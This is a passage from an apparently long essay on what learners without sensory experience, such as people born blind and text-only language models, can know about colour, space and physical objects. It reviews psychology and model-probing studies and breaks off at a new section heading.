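The usual objection is that someone can know what a colour looks like without having the abilities. Someone looking at a particular shade of red knows what it looks like, but a minute later she may be unable to imagine it or to pick it out from twenty similar shades. A defender can say that she has the ability while she is looking, but this begins to sound like another way of saying that she sees it. Other philosophers think that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Jackson eventually gave up his conclusion, but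 the dispute continues.

What Mary lacked matters less for knowledge of physical facts than one might expect. By the terms of the story, she could already predict what the tomato would do to the light, what the light would do to her brain, and what she would say when she saw it. If she was missing a fact, it wasn't one about how tomatoes or light behave. If she was missing an ability, she might have been able to get it without the experience. Lewis allowed that, in principle, a surgeon could give it to her by rearranging her brain. Perhaps engineers could do something similar for a text-only learner, though it isn't clear that such a system would be imagining anything.

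Mary can see, so her limitation isn't unique to learners that only read. Nobody who has studied how bats find moths by echo knows what it is like for the bat, if it is like anything, and more papers on bats wouldn't change this. Mary can leave the room, but people born blind spend their whole lives in something like her position with regard to colour.

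## What people born blind know about colour and appearance

Nobody can touch, hear or taste a colour, so a person born blind can learn about colour only from what other people say and what she works out for herself. Her knowledge of colour is therefore the closest human equivalent to knowledge gained from text. The match is far from exact, because she has other senses and a lifetime of handling things. When someone tells her that ripe tomatoes are red, she already knows tomatoes by touch, smell and taste, and she can ask questions. A text-only learner has none of these advantages, so it might fail to learn something about colour that blind people learn easily.

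Experiments by the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group suggest that blind people can understand colour in some depth but may not know arbitrary facts about it, such as that marigolds are yellow. This is almost the opposite of a common intuition, going back to John Locke, that Bedny describes in an article from the National Eye Institute (2021). On that view, a blind person could learn such facts but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

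### A four-year-old's knowledge of colour

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports some findings from Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's 1985 book on the language of young blind children. The children understood that someone can "look" without "seeing". One of them, four-year-old Kelli, knew that physical things have colours but mental ones don't, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

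Adults may have told Kelli the colours of the dog, the milk and the grass. People rarely say that thoughts have no colour, so she more likely worked that out from how they talk.

According to *Consensus Paper* (2023), many blind adults also know how colours are related, for example that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. Hume's man used the same kind of structural knowledge to find the gap where the missing blue belonged.

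### Sorting thirty animals

Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. They gave each person cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, and asked them to put animals of similar shape in the same pile. The participants then sorted the cards again by skin texture and by colour.

Thirty animals make 435 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two animals in the same pile. They then correlated the two groups' rankings of the pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated.

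The researchers also measured how easily sighted people put each property into words. They asked participants to describe their piles and calculated, for each animal, the chance that two words picked at random from the sighted group's descriptions would match.

| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Chance that two words match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 11% |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 17% |
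| Colour | 0.35 | 47% |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black or grey animals, but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, one would expect the two groups to agree most about colour, because it is the easiest to describe.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds and that birds have feathers can infer that ostriches have feathers. This doesn't work well for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

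Blind people's mistakes are the best evidence that they infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, which is a reasonable guess about a land mammal, while nearly all the sighted participants said skin. In another task, participants heard the names of three animals and picked the one whose shape differed most from the others. For parrot, ostrich and giraffe, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Blind people were more likely than sighted people to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

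Blind people were also less exact about size. Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted participants to order 13 animals by size, and the two groups' average orders were almost identical. But individual blind participants put only about 50% of the animals in the same position as a separate sighted group had, compared with 81% for sighted participants. Both groups knew that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows. People call many animals "large", and a listener can't learn from that word which of them is larger.

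#### The part that touch might play

Shape and texture also differ from colour in that people can feel them. A blind adult has probably stroked a dog and may have handled toy animals. Toy elephants are often furry, which may explain why some participants thought real ones were too. Locke argued that a blind person who has felt other shapes could learn a new statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. She can connect "round" to things she has held, but "white" only to other words. Kim and colleagues say they can't fully rule out touch as an explanation, though they point out that blind people learn a good deal about colour and other purely visual things.

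Animals may also be an especially hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) compared what blind and sighted people know about several kinds of things and found that they differed most on animals. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), most blind participants in a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting these foods into groups.

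### Why things have the colours they do

Bedny's group then asked about the reasons for objects' colours. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind and sighted people have similar ideas about which things vary in colour. Both think that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Drivers have to recognise a stop sign at once, so its colour matters to its function, but a car works equally well in any colour. Blind people also understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour.

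Both groups could also make predictions about new objects from their category alone, as Barratt explains in a digest for the British Psychological Society. This is strong evidence that blind people reason about colour, since nobody could have told them the colour of an object they had never heard of.

Blind people were much less reliable about the colours themselves. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one of the group's studies, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did. Connolly's result for fruit was better, so the exact figure probably depends on the participants and the questions.

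#### Counting the colours of a fairy tale book

Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. They used 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but be useless or distracting on the other.

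Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to the things that benefited from them, and by about the same amount. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. When asked about the fairy tale book, one blind participant explained that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. A sighted participant just said that the ones at home were colourful.

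Blind people's estimates also closely matched ratings of how much having many colours would help each thing do its job. But these ratings came from 20 sighted people, whose memories of how colourful such things are may have influenced them. Blind participants could also have heard that fairy tale books are colourful. Their explanations are better evidence that they reasoned from the maker's purpose, although people sometimes think of a reason only after they have answered.

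The researchers also gave the questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individuals in each group, which was lower than the correlation between people. It also gave more colours to things that benefited from having them. When asked about instruction manuals, it referred to "most I've seen", though it had never seen one. It presumably picked up the phrase from people who had, so its explanations are little evidence of how it arrived at its numbers.

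### Inference or word statistics

*Knowledge of animal appearance* started a dispute about where blind people's knowledge comes from. The psychologist Molly Lewis, with Zettersten and Lupyan, responded in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*. They used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words as it learns to predict which words appear near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The program has no mechanism for drawing inferences.

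Lewis and colleagues gave the program a version of the texture test by comparing the list for "shark" with the lists for "skin" and "feathers". They also compared the animals' lists with each other. The results correlated with both groups' judgments of shape, texture and colour, though the lists contained much less information about colour than about shape. The lists also contained information about which animals are related, which someone needs in order to learn that ostriches are birds and infer that they have feathers.

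Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al.*, agreed that language is probably a key source of blind people's knowledge of appearance, but thought that people use language differently from a program trained on text. On every property, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the program. The program also made mistakes that no person made, such as classifying goldfish as feathered.

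The embeddings show that even a very simple learner can get some of this information from ordinary text. Blind people may learn it differently, and the goldfish example suggests that they do.

#### White elephants

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, questioned a different step in Kim and colleagues' argument, the assumption that if sighted people can easily describe a colour, blind people will hear it described. Ostarek and colleagues counted the colour words used with the names of the 30 animals in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "gray elephant". Only a quarter of the colour descriptions gave the typical colour.

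This is the same reporting bias that produced the green bananas, and it weakens the case against learning from descriptions. If blind people hear inconsistent descriptions of animals' colours, their knowledge of those colours should be inconsistent too, as the sorting task found. Ostarek and colleagues also point out that people probably learn about kinds of animals through language. They think that learning from descriptions and learning by inference depend on each other, so neither comes first.

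In *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny answered that blind people don't follow these counts either. When blind participants named the colours in their piles, they were more likely to give an animal's typical colour than an unusual one. Many of the unusual colours in the subtitles came from names like the Red Lion Hotel and the Pink Panther, or from remarks about exceptions, such as black sheep. A listener who understands these phrases won't take them to describe an animal's usual colour.

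This is a good argument against learning by counting, but it doesn't show that blind people infer an animal's typical colour from what kind of animal it is. They may have learned that elephants are grey because someone told them, and sensibly ignored mentions of white elephants. Remembering a description correctly also takes some reasoning about what the speaker meant.

#### How "blue" becomes cold

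Ostarek's counts covered only colour words that occurred with an animal's name, but text can also link words indirectly. In *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan looked for such links in ratings from 12 blind and 20 sighted New Zealanders and 130 American students. Each person had rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The blind participants' ratings varied more, but they generally agreed with the sighted participants, for example that red is hot and white is clean.

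Embeddings trained on American fiction can also place a colour on a scale, such as cold to hot. Suppose each word's list has only two numbers, with "hot" at (3, 1) and "cold" at (1, 3). Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives the direction from cold to hot, (2, −2). If "red" is (2, 1) and "blue" is (1, 2), the cosine of the angle between that direction and each colour is 0.32 for red and −0.32 for blue, so red is nearer to hot and blue to cold. Real lists are much longer, but the calculation is the same. These positions predicted the ratings of both groups, slightly better for sighted people.

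Van Paridon and Lupyan removed sentences from the text and retrained the embeddings to find out where this information came from. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, about 1% of the text, made no real difference. Removing sentences with words that people had named as links, such as "ice" for blue and cold, took out 31% of the text and made the predictions much worse. Removing 80% of the text by another rule did less damage, so the loss wasn't simply due to having less text.

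The program had therefore learned that blue is cold mostly from sentences that didn't mention both "blue" and "cold". One of the most useful was about cold seaside air and didn't contain the word "blue". So even a program that isn't built to make inferences can combine separate pieces of text to learn something that no sentence states. It still learns only that the words go together. It may connect "red" and "ripe" through "tomato" without representing that tomatoes turn red because they ripen, whereas blind people can explain why things have the colours they do.

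Some evidence suggests that blind people rely on patterns in language more than sighted people do. In *Embodied language of emotions* (2023), participants said which parts of the body they associated with various emotions. The answers of people born blind had a correlation of 0.38 with word statistics, compared with 0.29 for sighted people. However, the difference is small, and the question was not about colour.

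An experiment could better distinguish between the explanations by controlling what people read. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026) calls for experiments that vary how often colours and concepts occur together and test what people learn. For example, one group could read many stories that mention a white "florb", and another could read only that florbs hide from predators in the snow. If both groups said that florbs are white, the researchers could ask what colour a florb would be if it lived in a forest.

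### Facts that someone has to state

Most blind people agree that school buses are yellow, an arbitrary fact that Hauptman and colleagues say they can have learned only because someone stated it. Blind people's knowledge of such facts is patchy, but this may depend more on how much a person hears and remembers than on what language can convey. The text-only GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. Smaller models don't always learn the usual colours and, unlike blind people, can be misled into calling bananas green, as Hauptman and colleagues report from a 2025 study by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan.

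Language therefore seems to teach people best about properties they can infer from something else they know, such as that ostriches have feathers or that stop signs are all the same colour. It is less reliable for arbitrary colours and fine differences in size. Physical facts vary in the same way. A reader who knows the law of falling can work out how far a stone falls in five seconds, but nearly every reader has to find the melting point of lead written down, like the colour of a school bus.

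## What models trained on text know about colour, space and objects

Marina Bedny's group had to infer what blind people know about colour from how they sorted cards and answered questions. Researchers who study a language model can also record every number the network calculates as it reads. But these numbers have no labels, and researchers can easily conclude from them that the model learned something it didn't.

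### How a probe works

When a language model processes the word "Oslo", each of its layers (the successive stages of its calculation) produces a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple model trained to calculate a quantity, such as a city's latitude, from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add the results.

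Suppose a layer produced only two activations for each city. The activations below are invented, but the latitudes are real.

| City | First activation | Second activation | True latitude | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 6.0 | 1.3 | 59.9 | 60 |
| Rome | 4.2 | 0.2 | 41.9 | 42 |
| Cairo | 3.0 | 0.9 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Madrid (not used in training) | 4.1 | 1.1 | 40.4 | 41 |

The probe learns from the first three cities to multiply the first activation by ten and ignore the second. It then predicts Madrid's latitude nearly correctly, which suggests that the first activation tracks latitude. Researchers usually report a score called R², which is 1 if the probe is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average latitude every time.

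A probe's good score can be misleading. With 5,000 activations and only 100 cities, some set of weights will almost always give the right answers for those cities, even if the "latitudes" are random numbers. Researchers therefore test the probe on cities that weren't in its training data, and often train another probe on shuffled answers for comparison.

Even when a probe really does recover information from a model, that doesn't show that the model uses it. Similarly, a stranger can often tell where people grew up from their accents, but people don't use their own accents to remember where they grew up.

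Finally, some of the knowledge may come from the probe, which was trained on true latitudes from an atlas and so contains information from outside the model.

### Where colour words sit

An early test of this kind used colour, because psychologists have measured how similar people find different colours. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These small, older language models were trained on text alone, without people ranking their answers.

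The human data came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. Each sample has a position in a colour space whose three dimensions are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. Distances in this space correspond roughly to how different two colours look. The position of "violet", for example, is the average position of all the samples that people called "violet".

They then took the 18 most common colour words and, for every pair, calculated how similar the model's activations were for the two words and how close the two colours were in the colour space. If the model's arrangement matched the human one, violet would be closer to purple than to olive in both.

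BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the colour space when the words appeared in simple sentences about objects. If we ignore ties, this means that the model and the colour space gave the same result in about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. The match was rather coarse. Violet was close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive, black and gray in both the model and the colour space, but the order of colours within such groups didn't consistently match.

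#### A probe that gets help from people

The researchers also trained a linear probe to predict the position of each of the 330 samples. For BERT, the probe explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than a probe trained on shuffled colours. This result is weaker evidence than the 62% of comparisons, although it sounds much better.

A language model has no activations for a colour sample, so the researchers averaged its activations for the words people had used to name the sample. If 30 people called a sample green and 21 called it turquoise, the probe received a mixture of "green" and "turquoise" in those proportions. The mixture indicates that the sample lies between the two colours, and that information came from people who had seen it. The probe could probably have done well even with an arbitrary list of numbers in place of each word's activations. Shuffling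 the colours doesn't reveal this problem, because it removes the information people supplied along with any from the model.

The scores of much simpler systems fit this explanation. A probe that used only counts of neighbouring words scored 70 to 72 points, and one that used the smallest version of BERT scored 73.

Comparing pairs of words avoids this problem, but there too, a set of simple word embeddings scored 0.23, almost the same as BERT. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that text contains some information about how colours are arranged, but poor evidence that language models are especially good at extracting it. Larger versions of BERT did, however, generally match the colour space better than smaller ones.

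The arrangement seems to come from many sentences about coloured things, much as the word embeddings in the last section connected "blue" with cold. The models probably didn't copy it from sentences that state it, because colour words that appeared more often in statements such as "the banana is yellow" didn't match the colour space any better. Words that people used to describe a wider variety of things matched better, and words common in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" matched worse. Abdou and colleagues also tried two models trained on pictures as well as text and found no major difference, though the test was coarse and might have missed what the pictures added.

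### Reading a map off a model

People often mention neighbouring cities together. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used this to recover a rough map from text without a neural network. Their method is like drawing a map from a table of distances, except that it treats cities as close if their names often appear near each other. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later showed that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth in a similar way. Text can therefore yield a map of a real or fictional place, and the map alone doesn't show which it is.

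In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) say that these studies covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak matches. They tried something similar on a much larger scale, giving the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world to Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and training linear probes to read off latitude and longitude. They also trained probes for places in the United States and New York City, and for the dates of people, works and news headlines. Llama 2 learned from text alone, and they used versions that Meta had not yet trained on people's preferences.

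The table shows results for the largest model. The last two columns give the error as the share of other items that the probe places closer to an item's correct answer than it places the item itself. Random answers would give 50%.

| What the probe had to find | R² | Usual error | Error when a whole group was left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 7% | 16% |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 12% | 19% |
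| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 26% | 43% |
| Years when historical figures died | 0.84 | 12% | 12% |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 11% | 12% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.75 | 18% | 20% |

A probe could reach an R² of 0.91 even if the model had no map and represented only which country each place is in. The probe could learn one latitude and longitude for each country and put every French town in the middle of France. It would score well because most of the variation in latitude is between countries, but the information about where each country is would be in the probe, not the model.

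Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probe relied only on which country a place is in. They left out every place in one country, trained the probe on the rest, and used it to predict the locations of the missing places. A probe that relied only on country membership would have no position for the missing country. Their probe did worse than when its training included places from every country, but much better than chance. It tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents space itself. They note that the probe could get a similar result by adding up a place's memberships in regions of different sizes, which needn't follow national borders.

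The New York test gives much less reason to think the model has a detailed map. When a whole borough was left out, the error was 43%, close to what guessing would give. Most of the places were obscure, so the model had probably read little about them.

#### Whether the model uses the map

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single units in the network whose activity tracked location or date, and found some. These units had formed while the model learned to predict text, before anyone trained a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this very strong evidence that the model uses the information, but a unit can track location without having much effect on the model's output. Changing the activations and observing the result is more informative. Yida Chen and colleagues did this with two smaller models in *More than Correlation* (2023) and found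 that changing the spatial information affected how well the models predicted words.

The probes show that Llama 2 arranges information from its training text in a way that a simple formula can turn into positions. They don't show that it derived the map from sentences about travel and neighbouring towns, as Louwerse and Zwaan's method did, because the answers could easily have been in the training text. Wikipedia gives coordinates for most well-known places and dates for most famous people.

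A map is a fairly static kind of structural knowledge. Gurnee and Tegmark say that such representations aren't a causal model of the world, though they may be an ingredient of one. A model could know where every town is without knowing what happens to a cart released on a hill.

### What people feel, and what models say they feel

Researchers can also test what a model knows with the questions that psychologists ask people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two collections of human ratings for about 4,400 words. Seven rating scales covered fairly general properties, such as how pleasant, concrete or large something is. Six measured how much people experience something through each of the senses, including sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it by acting with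 a particular part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions that the human participants received. At first the models produced objections that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no good evidence that the model agreed less.

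| Model | Trained on images? | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Bodily action (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both text-only models fell short of human agreement on every scale for the senses and bodily action. All four models are old by 2026, but the pattern is clear. The human ratings were public, so the models may have been trained on some of them, but copying is unlikely to explain the pattern because it would have improved their answers on the sensory scales too.

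Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did worst on bodily action. People may rarely describe their movements, which would be another case of reporting bias, or knowledge of bodily action may depend more on having a body. The ratings are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

#### What the pictures changed

GPT-4's ratings matched people's more closely than GPT-3.5's did, especially on scales that people associate with sight. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales, compared with 26% for Google's two models. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helps a model represent concepts as people do.

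However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI hasn't published. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text without images, and found that it performed comparably to GPT-4. They cite this result as support for their main conclusion, because DeepSeek-V3 also struggled with finer sensory and motor features. But the result weakens the argument about images, because if a text-only model can do about as well as GPT-4, some of GPT-4's improvement may have come from more text or better training.

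Some of the gap may also come from how models use the rating scales. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's performance. A few thousand numbers can't contain everything people know about smells and movements, so the model may already have had much of the relevant information. After this training, though, it was no longer strictly a text-only learner, because it had also learned from ratings by people with bodily experience.

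The gap also appears outside rating scales. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 language models. The original experiments asked people to list properties of abstract concepts, and the models' answers showed a large and consistent difference from people's. But the paper also found evidence of features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, inner states and social life. So a model may represent how people experience something but leave it out when it describes the thing freely.

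Qiu (2025) concludes that human-like concepts can emerge purely from predicting language, which is almost the opposite of what Xu and colleagues conclude. The two conclusions conflict less when we consider which parts of a concept each test measures. Text seems to teach models a good deal about how things are related and less about how strongly people experience them with a particular sense or limb. Only the first kind of knowledge is directly about how stones and flowers behave. A model could know that a petal tears more easily than a leaf and still misjudge how much people associate flowers with their torsos.

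### Text that prepares a model for pictures

If text gives a model some idea of how things look, the model should learn to use pictures more easily. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to See Before Seeing* by controlling the training text. They trained language models from scratch, so they knew each one had learned only from text before it was given pictures.

They then connected each model to a *vision encoder*, a separate network that turns a picture into numbers. They first froze both networks and used a million captioned pictures to train a small network connecting them. Next, they trained the combined system to follow instructions, using about two million examples with pictures and 1.5 million without, and tested it on 16 public sets of questions about pictures. Since these steps were the same for every model, differences in the scores should come mainly from the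 text each model was trained on before these steps.

The finished system's score is evidence about what it had learned from text, although the system isn't a text-only learner. Performance generally improved with larger models and more text.

The researchers sorted their text into passages that describe visible things and passages that involve reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science. A little visual description helped a lot, but adding more soon made little difference. Adding reasoning text kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the total. In a finer search, the best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

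Choosing a better mixture improved scores only slightly, however. The best mixture averaged 32.7% and the worst 30.7%. In a larger experiment with a trillion tokens, a mixture with more reasoning scored 38.6%, compared with 37.3% for one chosen to suit language tasks.

#### Seeing and working things out

Han and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing perception from reasoning. Reading the label on a chart takes mostly perception, while working out which of two objects is farther away takes more reasoning. Reasoning text helped with reasoning about pictures similarly with all three vision encoders they used. Perception depended more on the encoder and on training with pictures. No special kind of text reliably improved perception, though varied web text did best, particularly for noticing small objects.

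A model trained mostly on code can therefore get better at questions about pictures without learning much about how things look. It may instead have learned to follow a rule through several steps. When the researchers asked for explanations, another language model judged 4.5% of them logically sound when the training data contained no code, and still only 9.5% when it was all code.

There is better evidence that text teaches models about appearance itself. Han and colleagues cite work in which language models wrote programs that draw objects and scenes. Other researchers used the drawings to train vision systems, which then worked on real photographs. To produce useful drawings, a model must know something about which parts an object has and how they fit together. The drawings could partly come from programs in the training text, but people wrote those programs down too.

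#### Answers without a picture

Some questions about a picture can be answered without seeing the picture. For example, "yellow" is a sensible guess for the colour of a banana. To study this, Han and colleagues trained their models first on the questions and answers with the pictures removed, then with the pictures included. This raised one model's average score from 37.3% to 38.2%. Its score on questions that need general knowledge rose by about two points, while its score on reading text and charts fell slightly.

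They also asked several commercial models to choose which of four things was visible in a picture, but didn't attach one. Some models pointed out that there was no picture. Others chose an answer anyway, and Claude Opus 4.1 described an urban street with buildings and trees. A correct answer to a question about a picture therefore doesn't always show that the model used the picture, and some of what a model learns from text may be how to guess well.

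Han and colleagues used only still images in their experiments, so their results do not show what text can teach a model about movement, which matters more than appearance for knowing how a stone falls.

### How words look and sound

Text has physical properties, such as the shapes of letters and the sound of rhymes, that a model reading tokens doesn't see or hear as people do. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, argue that models trained only on language therefore don't learn these properties.

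H-TEST consists of ten sorting tasks. In one, the phrases in group A end with a punctuation mark and those in group B don't. In others, group A contains rhyming words, palindromes or a word that appears twice in a row. The model sees up to 50 sorted examples and has to put a new one in the right group. The prompt leaves out the rule, because the model could otherwise use memorised facts, such as that "elephant" starts with "e" and that "e" is a vowel.

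Most of the language-only models averaged between 45% and 52%, and guessing would give 50%. Larger models from the same families did little better, and more examples didn't help much. Asking the models to reason step by step generally lowered their scores. The models can't have copied the answers, since most of the items were odd inventions such as "Octopus in Space Butterfly".

But the results don't show that the models failed for lack of senses. A model can detect that a word appears twice in a row from its repeated tokens, without any senses, yet Llama 2 got only 32.5% on that task. It more likely had trouble working out an unstated rule from examples. Claude 2, which Lee and Lim class as language-only, got 77.5% on rhymes, while random guessing would rarely score above 57% on 200 questions. Claude 2 could have learned about rhymes from poems, song lyrics and rhyming dictionaries.

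Newer models tested in the same paper did much better. GPT-4 scored over 80% at first. Lee and Lim couldn't reproduce this a few weeks later, but GPT-4o reached a similar score. OpenAI trained both models on images, so they aren't clean tests of learning from text. Lee and Lim compared other models with and without image training, but couldn't explain the improvement. H-TEST is therefore good evidence that many models of its time were bad at these tasks, but only weak evidence of a permanent limit on text-only learners.

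### Everyday things in use

The studies so far reveal little about what objects do when someone uses them. The best-known early test of this was PIQA, which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published in 2019. Each question gives a practical goal and two proposed methods, only one of which would work. For example, one question asks how to separate an egg yolk from the white using an empty water bottle. One option is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, and the other is to press it against the yolk and keep pushing. Letting go works because the bottle expands and sucks the yolk in.

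PIQA tests physical common sense by asking which of two answers is the better way to do an everyday task. People got about 95% of the questions right, but the best model tested, RoBERTa, got only 77%. It had particular trouble when the two answers differed in words such as "before" and "after" or "top" and "bottom". Bisk and colleagues, who created the test, took the gap as a sign that learning from language alone is limiting.

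Each question has only two possible answers, so guessing raises the scores and makes the gap in knowledge look smaller than it was. Someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will get *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 right on average, so she could score 77% by knowing only 54% of them.

| Year | Who answered | Score | Share known, if the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | People | 95% | 90% |
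| 2019 | RoBERTa | 77% | 54% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 83% | 66% |
| 2021 | UNICORN | 90% | 80% |

All three models learned from text alone. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues made UNICORN by further training a text model on several collections of everyday questions, including PIQA's practice questions. Within two years, text-only models had closed most of the gap.

Some of the improvement could have come from memorisation. The people who wrote the questions took ideas from a website of do-it-yourself instructions, and OpenAI found that GPT-3's training text contained some of the pages they had used. OpenAI flagged 29% of the questions as possibly affected. GPT-3 scored about three percentage points lower on the rest, but so did a much smaller model that could memorise far less. OpenAI therefore suspected that the flagged questions were easier, in which case memorisation made little difference to the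 score.

Reading instructions is also a legitimate way to learn what a bottle does. Copying is a problem only if the model can't apply what it has read to another object. PIQA partly tests this, because the wrong answer often differs from the right one by a word or two, but it doesn't require the model to predict anything new. A score of 90% shows that text-only models know a lot about which methods work, but not that they could work out what size of bottle an ostrich egg would need.

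PIQA no longer distinguishes leading models well, and most of them also learn from images. Their high scores therefore add little to the evidence from older text-only models.

### An object on a moving table

In an interview with Lex Fridman in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a language model, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought that no text in the world explained this.

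His premise is false. Physics textbooks have long included problems about a block resting on a cart that is being pulled. Friction between the two makes the block move with the cart. If the coefficient of static friction is 0.3, friction can accelerate the block at up to 0.3 × 9.8, or about 2.9 metres per second per second. If the cart accelerates faster than that, the block slides. A reader of such a problem can learn that an object moves with the table under it, why it does, and when it slides instead.

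People also write about exceptions to the rule that objects move with what they rest on. Descriptions of someone whipping a tablecloth out from under the dishes make sense only if dishes usually move with the cloth. A reader who never saw a textbook could infer the rule from these descriptions, or from complaints about coffee cups left on car roofs.

GPT-4 easily answered questions like LeCun's about a year later, as Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Most of its training text predates the interview, so it probably didn't copy the answer from people arguing with LeCun, but it could have learned it from textbooks. GPT-4 is an imperfect test of learning from text alone because it also trained on images, although still images don't show a table moving.

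LeCun could still make the more plausible claim that many ordinary physical events have no written description. Honey folding as it lands on toast is a better example than the table. But his mistake suggests that people are bad at judging what a large body of text contains. We don't remember reading that objects on a table move with it, because we already knew it and had no reason to notice.

#### Failures that may be fundamental

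Peiyang Song, Pengrui Han and Noah Goodman are more pessimistic about models' physical reasoning. Their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (February 2026) classifies failures of physical reasoning in text as fundamental, meaning they come from how language models are built and are likely to affect many tasks.

A survey of failures helps show where models go wrong, but it is less useful for explaining why. It collects cases in which some model failed, and many of those models are older than the survey. If the basic design caused a failure, we would expect the failure to persist in later models with the same design. On PIQA it largely didn't, even though RoBERTa, GPT-3 and UNICORN are all *transformers*, the type of network behind nearly all language models, and differ mainly in size and training. This doesn't show that every failure in the survey will disappear, but it is a reason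 to doubt that the basic design is the cause until someone has tested several generations of models.

A fundamental failure also isn't necessarily a failure to learn physics from text. The models that lost the doubling and halving game had all its rules. Similarly, a model might know how friction works but make a mistake in the fourth step of a problem about three blocks and a pulley. Giving it videos of blocks might not prevent that mistake.

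The two explanations predict different results on questions about movement. If text-only models lack information, a model of the same size that has also trained on videos should do much better, even on easy questions. If the models have trouble carrying out the steps, both should do well on easy questions and get worse as the number of steps grows. Researchers could compare the two explanations using Han and colleagues' method of controlling what a model learns before testing it.

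## Whether a learner can find laws its text does not state

A model that says gravity weakens with the square of the distance may have worked this out, or it may be repeating one of the many books that say so. Any test that uses known physics has this problem. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) avoids it by using invented worlds, as ARIA did. Researchers can also withhold a real law by giving a learner only numbers, or only books written before anyone discovered the law. This is a harder test because the learner has to find the law on its own.

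### Laws from columns of numbers

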